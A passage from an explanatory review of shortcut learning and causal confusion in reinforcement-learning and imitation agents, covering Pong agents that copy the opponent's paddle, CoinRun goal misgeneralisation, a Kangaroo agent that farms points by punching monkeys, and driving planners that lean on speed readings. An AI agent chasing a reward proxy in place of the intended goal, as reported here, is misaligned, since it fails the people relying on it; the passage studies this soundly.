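Other automatic methods intervene on the agent's actions. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2025) add a random shift to each action and fit a simplified causal model, with a single summary cause, to explain the resulting changes in total reward. They used it to find biases and failure modes in policies for swinging a pendulum and playing robot table tennis. Such shifts push an agent off its usual path, so they might expose a habit like the one in the icy maze. They would not show whether the agent was following the floor or the pill, because the two would still match in every run. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses interventions on actions to sort an agent's observations into those it can affect and those it cannot. The floor type and the pill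 position would both fall into the second group, whichever one the agent was following.

Checking the reason for each decision can sometimes remove a misleading cue's influence without identifying the cue. In the experiment where a meaningless tag prompted a language-model agent to search the web, Yang and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. A second language model judged whether the tool was needed, based on the question and the proposed call. On the school mathematics problems, the penalty cut the search rate on tagged questions to 0.2%, the same as on untagged ones, and accuracy on the tagged questions rose by about 10 percentage points, to 92.8%. This method required no information about the tag, but it did require a way to tell when a search is useful, much as the DeepMind analysts needed to know that the agent should follow the pill.

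Automatic detection can itself mistake a correlate for a cause. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes methods for automatically detecting and correcting spurious correlations as still underexplored. An experiment with a robot arm illustrates the difficulty. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In its training demonstrations, a white background went with the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The arm succeeded 44% of the time.

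According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a tool that trains classifiers to tell failed runs from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The background was white in every test run, so the classifiers could use the stacked book, but not the background, to tell the runs apart. *CUPID* (2025), a method that estimates how each training demonstration affects the policy's later performance, traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. Rebalancing the training data on that basis raised the success rate to 84%.

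## Atari players that watch the opponent and not the ball

In Pong, a video game of table tennis, the learning agent and the game's own program each move a paddle up and down on opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and well-trained agents usually win by nearly 21 points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent can win by this much while largely ignoring the ball.

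### How the opponent's paddle came to stand in for the ball

The program moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between them.

```
              B  (height of the ball)
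             / \
            v   v
            E   P
  (height of the   (where the agent's
   opponent's       paddle needs to be)
   paddle)
```

In Pong, the ball's height is a common cause of the opponent's paddle height and the correct height for the agent's paddle. An agent that copies the opponent's height will nearly always be in the right place, so the reward does not favor tracking the ball instead. The ball also flickers on the screen, which the researchers think makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

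In Pong, the opponent follows the ball however the agent plays, so the link between them does not come from the agent's own habits, as the link in the icy maze did. Training on old experience, which helped in the maze, therefore offers no protection in Pong.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered that an agent playing Pong can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They found this with SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), whose decisions people can read. SCoBots turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

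### What the importance maps left open

Most Atari agents are neural networks that take in raw images and contain no readable rule. Researchers often inspect them with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the network's choice. For agents trained on Pong with PPO and DQN, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looks like good play, since a skilled player watches both the ball and the opponent to aim past the opponent's paddle.

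However, an importance map shows which parts of the image matter but not how the agent uses them. It would highlight the opponent's paddle whether the agent was aiming away from it or copying its height. The maps correctly showed that the paddle mattered, but observers wrongly assumed the more flattering explanation, that the agent was aiming away from it.

To find out which reason was correct, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the neural networks and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play.

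### Freezing the opponent in the game's memory

Hiding the opponent removes something the agent has seen in every training frame. A milder test, LazyEnemy, leaves the opponent on the screen but stops it from following the ball when the agent needs to know where the ball is going.

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) changes the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. Two memory cells, 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. The software compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine its direction. While the ball is approaching the agent, the software keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball. The opponent can move again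 once the agent returns the ball.

This should make Pong easier for the agent, because the opponent is more often out of position when the ball comes back. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six algorithms with this change. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
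|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People with brief practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Its score fell by only 3 points, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. So not every agent depends on the shortcut, even though it is available to all of them. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA that might explain this but test none of them. One is its larger neural network. According to the main text, only IMPALA had such a network, but according to the appendix, PPO used a similar one.

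### Seventeen games and a test on people

Pong was one of 17 games in the 2025 study. Blüml and colleagues took agents trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and tested them without further training on 32 variations. Some variations changed colours, and others stopped the traffic, removed enemies or rearranged a maze. Each agent played 30 rounds of each version.

For 15 of the games, the researchers also tested people on one variation. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained in the final dataset after the researchers excluded some for reasons such as having stopped playing or reporting technical problems. The results section instead mentions 134 randomly selected people, at least eight per game, but the paper does not explain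 that number. The better-supported number for the human scores is 128, because the paper describes the exclusions that led to it.

To compare players with very different scores, the researchers calculated a relative change:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is a player's score in the original game, and R is the score of random play. M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. A change of −100% means the player has become no better than random.

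By this measure, people improved in 13 of the 15 games and got worse in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half of its performance in 10 games. One of these was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. When the floes were lined up and motionless, the average human score rose from 1,373 to 7,540, while IMPALA's fell from 281 to 0. The five games in which IMPALA avoided a large loss were Asterix, Freeway, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

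One of IMPALA's ten losses depends on how the measure treats random play. In Bowling with only the top pins standing, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90.

### Whether the variations are really easier

An agent may score lower in a changed game because it relied on a false cue, because the new version is harder, or because the new version looks unlike anything in its training, which would be ordinary distribution shift. Blüml and colleagues say that they chose changes that simplify the game, and that people who know the original do no worse on the changed versions. If so, added difficulty cannot explain why the agents fail.

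The human results support this reply less firmly than they seem to. Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement may be due to learning. A second group that played the original game throughout would have shown how much. The players were also beginners, and a change that doesn't hurt beginners might still hurt experts. Their Pong score of −15.2 could not fall much further, and a gain of 3 points counts as an improvement of about 55% because it is measured against their small margin over random play. With the opponent frozen, most of the agents played about as well as these beginners.

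Larger rewards can also look like better play. In Asterix, the variation replaces the hero with Obelix, and random play's score rises from 219 to 2,063. People's scores rise about fifteenfold, probably in large part because objects are worth more points.

A better way to check a variation's difficulty is to train a new agent on it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues did this in 2024, training PPO agents for 10 million frames, and also tested a few people on each game.

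| Game and variation | PPO, original game | Same PPO agents, variation | PPO trained on the variation | People, original → variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Freeway, cars of one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
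| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

LazyEnemy is no harder than ordinary Pong, because an agent that learns on the altered game scores 18.1 with the same algorithm and the same amount of training.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the same check gives the opposite result. People find these games easier without the dangers, but PPO learned nothing when trained on those versions. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points as the rescue, so the agent learns to stay at the bottom and punch. Without the monkeys, it loses that source of points, and an agent trained from scratch never gets far enough to discover another. The badly chosen reward therefore explains the score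 of 0 without any misleading cue.

### Ms. Pac-Man and the recoloured boxers

In the 2025 study, people's average score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 997 to 674 when the maze changed, while PPO's fell from 7,225 to 357. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the human players were tired or had memorised safe routes that did not carry over to the new maze. Either could be true, but the researchers define a simplification as a change after which people do at least as well, so the new maze does not qualify. Neither does the variation of Bank Heist that replaces two banks with police cars, where people did slightly worse and every agent that worked from raw images scored 0.

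The small 2024 test found that people improved in a different Ms. Pac-Man maze, but results varied so widely between players that the test is weak evidence. PPO could learn the new maze when trained on it, so the maze was not too hard for the algorithm. The original agents had most likely memorised routes. Memorising routes is a failure to learn navigation, but it does not involve using one object as a stand-in for another, as Pong agents do when they track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

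Colour changes raise a different problem. In Boxing, making the agent's own boxer red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1. The rules, the opponent's behaviour and every relation between the objects stayed the same, so the change did not break any link between a cue and success. PPO receives the game as small greyscale images, in which a new colour becomes a new shade of grey, and it apparently could no longer recognise its boxer. An agent given the objects' outlines as filled shapes scored 96 in both versions.

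Such a drop can even be a good sign, as in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Colouring all the bricks red left PPO's score about the same, at 413 compared with 391, but colouring the paddle and the ball red cut it to 4. The agent depended on the paddle and the ball, as any agent that plays Breakout properly must, but it failed to recognise them when their colour changed.

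Blüml and colleagues show convincingly that most of these agents are fragile. Their broader conclusion, that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, needs separate evidence for each game. They acknowledge that the size of a drop in performance is hard to interpret without a common scale of difficulty.

### A control that would isolate the cue

The evidence is strongest for Pong. The SCoBots' decision tree shows the rule directly, and Delfosse and colleagues then trained SCoBots that could not see the opponent. These scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that could see it. An agent can therefore play well without seeing the opponent. The restricted agents also did well when the opponent was invisible, but this was inevitable because hiding it did not change what they observed.

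For the neural networks, unfamiliarity is still a possible explanation. In ordinary play the opponent's paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, so a frozen opponent creates combinations that the agent has never seen. This is the same lack of overlap as in the grass-and-sand maze, and the remedy is similar. An experimenter could pause the game as the ball approaches, write a new height for the opponent into memory, leave the ball alone, and record where the agent moves. The quantity of interest is

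P(A | do(E = e), B = b),

where A is the height to which the agent moves its paddle. An agent that follows the ball will give the same answer for every e. An agent that follows the opponent will move towards e, so its errors will have a predictable direction. If the agent is merely confused by an unusual screen, its errors should have no such relation to e. A final score cannot distinguish these last two cases, because a missed ball costs one point whatever the reason.

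The experiment also needs a control change that is as noticeable as moving the opponent but unrelated to the ball. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a similar comparison in Breakout, recolouring the bricks in one test and the score display and the wall above in the other, so that both tests altered a similar number of pixels. In Pong, an experimenter could recolour the score display or freeze the opponent only while the ball is moving away from the agent. If those changes did little harm and moving the opponent caused errors in the predicted direction, unfamiliarity would no longer plausibly explain those errors. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of the Atari games that researchers can edit directly, should make such tests easier to build.

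### CoinRun and the coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent's errors do follow a pattern. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

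A Pong agent cannot return the ball when its opponent is frozen, but the CoinRun agent keeps its skills when the coin is moved. It still avoids enemies and crosses obstacles, but goes to the wrong place. General confusion or added difficulty cannot easily explain this, since a confused agent would not finish the level so reliably. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

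Success rates can conceal the problem, because an agent heading for the end of a level will often run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

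Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, calculating how often an agent that ignored the coin would touch an invisible one. Their agent failed less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The coin apparently influenced the agent slightly, though the same caution about general skill may apply.

Varying the coin's position during training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in different proportions of levels, and found that more variety made the agents more likely to pursue the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that when the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent collected it anywhere in the test levels. Small displacements were apparently enough to separate the coin from the end wall.

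The 2023 study tried a method that needs no extra rewards. Its agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. Where the ordinary agent stayed stuck at the end, this one went back for the coin.

### Agents that see objects or learn causes

Giving an agent a list of objects instead of raw pixels solves the problem of colour, because the software has already recognised the objects. In the 2025 study, SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But the performance of agents that received objects still fell sharply in most games where the rules or layout had changed.

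In Pong, the opponent's paddle is one of the objects, so the false cue remains available. Even so, the scores of PPO agents that saw the objects as filled shapes fell only from 19 to 12 in LazyEnemy, while the scores of PPO agents that saw ordinary images fell from 18 to −15. The reason is unclear, but the agents with filled shapes trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so they may have had less time to learn to rely on the opponent's paddle.

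How the list describes each object's position also affects an agent's score. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games with positions measured either from a corner of the screen or from the player. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, measuring from the player raised the average score from 0.54 to 1.10. On the HackAtari variations, agents given positions measured from the player lost 4% of their score, compared with 30% for those given positions measured from the corner.

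The improvement comes from measuring distances from the player. These distances stay the same if the whole scene shifts, so the agent does not have to relearn its response at every position. But measuring from the player does not remove a misleading object. In Pong, it directly gives the agent the vertical distance between the two paddles, which is the quantity that the SCoBots' tree had misused. A small average loss therefore does not show that an agent has stopped watching its opponent.

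A more ambitious approach is to learn the game's causal rules. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* introduces COMET, a method that records a game's memory and searches for formulas that predict how each value changes. From about 8,000 steps of human play, it correctly identified the memory cells that hold the ball's horizontal and vertical speed in Pong. But it also used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed. The two speeds nearly always match, and the search favors a simple formula over the true rule, in which the opponent's speed depends on whether the ball is above or below it.

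COMET made much the same mistake as the agents because it learned from records in which the ball and the opponent moved together. Its developers propose to correct this by changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether this directly changes the opponent's speed. They have not yet added such interventions to the method, or tested whether an agent that plans with the resulting model would follow the ball.

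## Driving systems that predict the driver without watching the road

Many driving policies learn by imitation. Engineers record a human driver, then train a neural network to predict the driver's actions, or the car's path over the next few seconds, from the sensor readings at each moment. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. However, the training data come from the human's driving, and once the network controls a car, its own actions affect which situations it meets.

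### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only B drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so A has learned to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out.

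```
              Z  (traffic and braking a moment ago)
             / \
            v   v
            L   H  →  A
      (brake    (hazard   (driver
       light)    ahead)    brakes now)
```

The light accompanies braking but does not cause it. The traffic and the driver's action a moment earlier affect both the light and the hazard the driver is reacting to now. If an experimenter switched the light on by hand, the driver would carry on as before.

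Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, the driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty, and the brake light lags the pedal by one frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after release, so it predicts 198 of every 200 frames correctly. A policy that brakes for hazards but starts and stops three frames late predicts 194 correctly. The first policy has the lower prediction error, but it can never stop the car, because it brakes only if the light is already on, and when the policy is driving, the light comes on only if it brakes.

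Extra information can therefore reduce prediction error while making the driving worse. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because the light coincides with the human driver's braking in those recordings too. This misleading correlation comes from the human's driving, not from the agent's own route as in the Frozen T-Maze, and it no longer holds when the policy takes over.

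De Haan and colleagues looked for this effect in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations. In the confounded version of each task, the imitating network also received the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the network with the number predicted held-out actions better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, the confounded networks either needed many more demonstrations to match the unconfounded ones or never matched them.

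A car's recent path can have the same effect in real driving data, where nobody plants such a number. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without that path as an input.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
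| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary a lot, but all three measures of driving favour the network that predicted less accurately.

### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues could not determine from recordings alone which variables the demonstrator was using. In the confounded MountainCar task, the two real causes and the misleading variable each carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action. After the researchers accounted for the previous state and action, each carried less than 0.03 bits. The previous state and action fully determine the car's current position and speed, so these add no new information. A standard causal-discovery algorithm would therefore wrongly conclude that none of the variables mattered.

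The remedy therefore relies on experiments. It begins by dividing the observation into n separate features. MountainCar supplies these directly, while for the Atari games a second network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Each feature either influences the demonstrator or does not, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, which is more than a billion when n is 30. De Haan and colleagues write a graph as a list G of ones and zeros and train a single network f to cover all of them:

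π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

X is the observation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so a zero in G erases the corresponding feature. G changes at random during training, so the network learns to predict the action from any subset of the features. Fixing G afterwards gives a policy that uses only the chosen subset.

The researchers then choose the graph. If the demonstrator is still available, they run a mixture of the policies, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. They then favour the graphs whose policies match the answers.

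If the demonstrator is not available, the method uses trial runs. It samples a graph, runs that graph's policy for one episode, and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a weight to every feature so that the sum of the included features' weights predicts the reward. Graphs with high predicted rewards then become more likely to be sampled. Because each weight estimates how much a feature helps or hurts, the search needs far fewer than 2ⁿ episodes for n features, but it could overlook features that help only in combination.

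With trial runs, the method performed nearly as well as the unconfounded networks on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and it selected the correct causes in both. It also improved scores in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched unconfounded networks that used the same compressed images. Asking the demonstrator questions helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. The researchers' explanation is that agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

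The method also needs features that separate causes from misleading variables. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's variables so that each new feature mixed the two, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions.

In Pong, the method kept the features encoding the ball and paddles and dropped those encoding the number. The demonstrator was itself a PPO agent, so the opponent's paddle may have been a real cause of its actions, as it was for the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied. A policy that correctly identifies the causes of an expert's actions will also copy any shortcuts the expert uses.

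Trial runs with an unfinished policy would be dangerous in a real car. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids them by varying the starting conditions of the demonstrations. For each observed feature, the method looks for an aspect of the starting state that is statistically linked to both that feature and the expert's later actions. If it finds none, it hides the feature from the learner. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a real cause, though it may leave a misleading feature visible. It tests the method only on two simple control tasks. Hiding features also cannot help when the human driver used information that the car does not record, such as the sound of a horn.

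### Is the cue at fault, or the feedback?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. They attribute the gap between good prediction and bad driving to distribution shift, made worse by feedback between a policy's errors and its later inputs. On this view, the brake light is a problem because its meaning changes when the policy takes over. A policy trained on the situations its own driving produces would learn how much weight to give the light, without anyone having to work out the causal graph.

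Some of de Haan and colleagues' own results support this. They also tested two methods, DAgger and GAIL, that don't identify causes. In DAgger, the policy acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the policy is retrained on those answers. DAgger eventually did well with the confounded inputs, although it needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. GAIL trains the policy in the simulator until its behaviour resembles the expert's. On Hopper, it did about equally well with and without the misleading variable.

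Both sides agree that the misleading variable would do no harm if the situations never changed, but they disagree about what to fix. Removing a cue can take far fewer episodes. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to match what the causal method achieved in tens, and it never rose above chance on the Atari games. But some feedback problems involve no misleading cue. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane, meets views that are rare in the recordings, and drifts further until it leaves the road. This policy may be looking at the right thing, but it lacks practice at recovering. Removing a car's recent history to hide the driver's last action also discards useful evidence about the traffic.

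### A planner without cameras

The same question arose on a larger scale with nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Researchers commonly use it for open-loop tests of planners, the systems that choose a car's path. The planner receives recorded camera images and other readings and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The usual scores are the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the share of predicted paths that would have hit a vehicle or pedestrian.

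Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network with no view of the road. Its only input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average position error was 0.29 m, about 20% lower than the 0.37 m of VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD had slightly fewer collisions, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues describe their network as an impractical toy that could not drive a real car.

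The network's error was 0.97 m when its only input was the car's recent path. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, adding velocity to 0.35 m, and adding the command to 0.29 m. The command contains part of the answer because researchers compute it from the recorded future. It is "turn left" if the car moves more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds. VAD receives the same kind of command, so the command does not explain why the small network did better.

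Zhai and colleagues also list an error of 1.03 m for UniAD, another leading planner, but that figure comes from a different way of averaging errors over time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) gives UniAD's error as 0.69 m under the averaging that VAD uses. The small network's error is still lower, but by less than in the original table.

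### What the car's speed reveals

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, investigated why so little information was enough. They removed the recent path from the small network's input, since a human had driven it, and kept the velocity, acceleration, heading angle and command. The network's error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD when those planners also received the car's motion directly. A version of VAD with cameras but without the motion data had an error of 1.25 m, which was worse than the 0.83 m error of a rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed.

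Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight ahead. On a straight road, the distance that the car covers in the next t seconds is

y(t) = v·t + ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)·a(s) ds,

where v is the current speed and a(s) is the acceleration that the driver will choose s seconds from now. The first term needs only a speedometer. The second depends on the driver's response to the road, and it is zero if the driver holds a steady speed. When it does matter, it matters a great deal: a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² ends up 9 m short of the steady-speed position after three seconds. But if this happens in one sample out of 50, a planner that misses it every time adds only 0.18 m to its average error at the three-second mark.

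```
              S  (road and traffic that the driver saw)
             / \
            v   v
            V → Y
     (current    (position over the
      speed)      next 3 seconds)
```

Unlike the brake light, speed affects where the car goes next, as the arrow from V to Y shows. It also reflects what the driver saw. A driver who has noticed a red light may already be slowing down, so the car's speed and acceleration give a network information about the light even though it cannot see it. Once the network drives, that information disappears, because the speed then reflects only what the network has responded to.

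### Changing the speed reading

Li and colleagues changed VAD's inputs one at a time to find out which it was using. Their table also includes a new measure, the share of predicted paths that hit a kerb.

| Input to VAD | Position error | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
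| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

With blank images, VAD could not detect objects or road markings, but its position error rose by only 9 cm. False speed readings led to far larger errors. Setting the speed to zero raised the error by more than 1,500% in the version that Li and colleagues tested. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated this test in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* on a version of VAD that they had trained themselves, and its error rose from 0.61 m to 5.54 m, an increase of more than 800%.

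These percentages are less informative than they look. Suppose a car moves at a steady v metres per second and a planner predicts it will stay where it is. Under VAD's averaging, the errors at one, two and three seconds are 0.75v, 1.25v and 1.75v, with a mean of 1.25v. A stationary plan would therefore produce an error of 6.16 m if the cars averaged about 4.9 m/s. If VAD's planned distance is proportional to the speed reading, halving the reading and multiplying it by 1.5 should each produce an error of about 3.1 m. The measured errors were 3.19 m and 3.20 m.

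VAD's planned distance thus follows the speed reading almost exactly. Some dependence on speed is correct, because a stationary car will not cover 15 m in the next three seconds. A better planner might have detected from the recent camera images that the car was moving, but any planner that uses its speedometer will make errors when the speedometer is wrong. The size of the increase in error mostly reflects how fast the human was driving and how small the original error was.

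The results with blank images are better evidence that VAD makes little use of its view of the road. They show that cameras contribute little to its score on nuScenes, but they don't show what VAD would do if someone stepped in front of the car. A sharper test would keep the speed fixed, add a pedestrian or stopped vehicle to the scene, and check whether the planned path changes.

Two planners built on VAD aim to reduce its dependence on speed. AdaptiveAD (Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes one plan from the scene without information about the car's motion and another with it, then combines them. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attempts to apply the adjustment formula inside the network. The researchers run an existing VAD model over the training data and group its internal descriptions of objects, maps and traffic into 19 typical contexts. They then train a new network to remove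 the part of each description that the context predicts.

| Planner | Error with correct speed | Error with speed set to zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, retrained | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 808% |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 m | 4.08 m | 768% |
| VAD-tiny, retrained | 0.74 m | 6.94 m | 838% |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 4.80 m | 789% |

Both planners have lower errors than their baselines with and without the correct speed, but their errors increase by nearly the same proportion as the baselines' without it, so the evidence that they rely less on speed is modest. CausalVAD's theoretical justification is also weaker than its use of the adjustment formula implies, because nothing guarantees that 19 groups of a network's own internal descriptions will block every back-door path. CausalVAD did reduce the error on turns, where VAD-tiny was weak, from 1.07 m to 0.69 m.

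### The case for better recordings

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop tests, attributing their problems to the choice of samples and metrics. Of the 6,019 nuScenes validation samples, 5,309 carry the command to go straight, and extending the car's current motion is often enough for those. Turns are harder and still reveal differences between planners. On right turns, VAD's predicted paths led to collisions in 0.81% of samples, compared with 0.33% for UAD, the paper's own planner. Open-loop tests are also quick to run, which helps researchers develop new methods. Li and colleagues, who criticise the benchmark, add that it is still hard to reproduce real camera images and the behaviour of other road users in a simulator.

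UAD also did better than VAD in closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator, with a driving score of 71.63 on long routes compared with 30.31 for VAD. In this case, the open-loop and closed-loop rankings agreed.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. The small network that Li and colleagues tested had a lower position error than UniAD, but its paths hit the kerb in 2.93% of samples, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. A change that improves one metric can also worsen another. An optional last step in UniAD moves the planned path away from other vehicles. In a version given less information about the car's motion, this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb hits from 1.72% to 7.83%.

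More turns and better metrics would make it harder to score well without looking at the road, but they would not remove the problem, because every sample in a recording still starts from the human's position and speed. By the time a car is turning, the driver has usually slowed down and begun to steer, so the decision can still be predicted from the car's motion. Starting samples just before the driver reacts would help with this. Open-loop tests also leave out the feedback that Spencer and colleagues consider central, and only closed-loop tests address that.

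### Closed-loop scores in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores as secondary evidence of driving quality and caution that some simulator tests are less closed-loop than they appear. In the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the planner makes one plan from recorded observations, and the simulator follows it for a few seconds while the other traffic does not react to the car. Yang and colleagues therefore class this version as an open-loop test with simulation-based metrics. The second version adds artificial views that depend on the first plan. In Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, the planner controls the car throughout and the other vehicles react to it.

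NAVSIM scores no longer distinguish planners well. Of the 21 planners in the survey with a score on the first version of NAVSIM, 19 fall between 88.7 and 91.7 out of 100. On Bench2Drive, the share of successful runs ranges from 30.6% to 73.7%. Only three planners in the survey have results on both benchmarks. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of the three, at 94.9, but succeeds in 40.5% of Bench2Drive runs. AutoVLA has the lowest, at 89.1, but succeeds in 57.7%. Three planners are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving.

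TakeVLA, the planner with the 73.7% success rate, trains on cases where a human had to take over from the system. The feedback explanation implies that this kind of recovery practice should help, but TakeVLA also differs from its rivals in other ways. Tests on real roads remain rare, and their results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors and routes differ.

Tang and colleagues also ran their speed test on Bench2Drive in the 2025 study. Open-loop error greatly overstated the harm from halving VAD's speed reading. The error became five times as large, but the driving score fell only from 44.35 to 41.22 and the success rate from 16.9% to 13.2%, possibly because a planner in control of the car can keep extending a plan that was too short. Setting the reading to zero did much more harm, reducing the driving score to 14.63 and the success rate to 3.5%.

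### Correct explanations and correct driving

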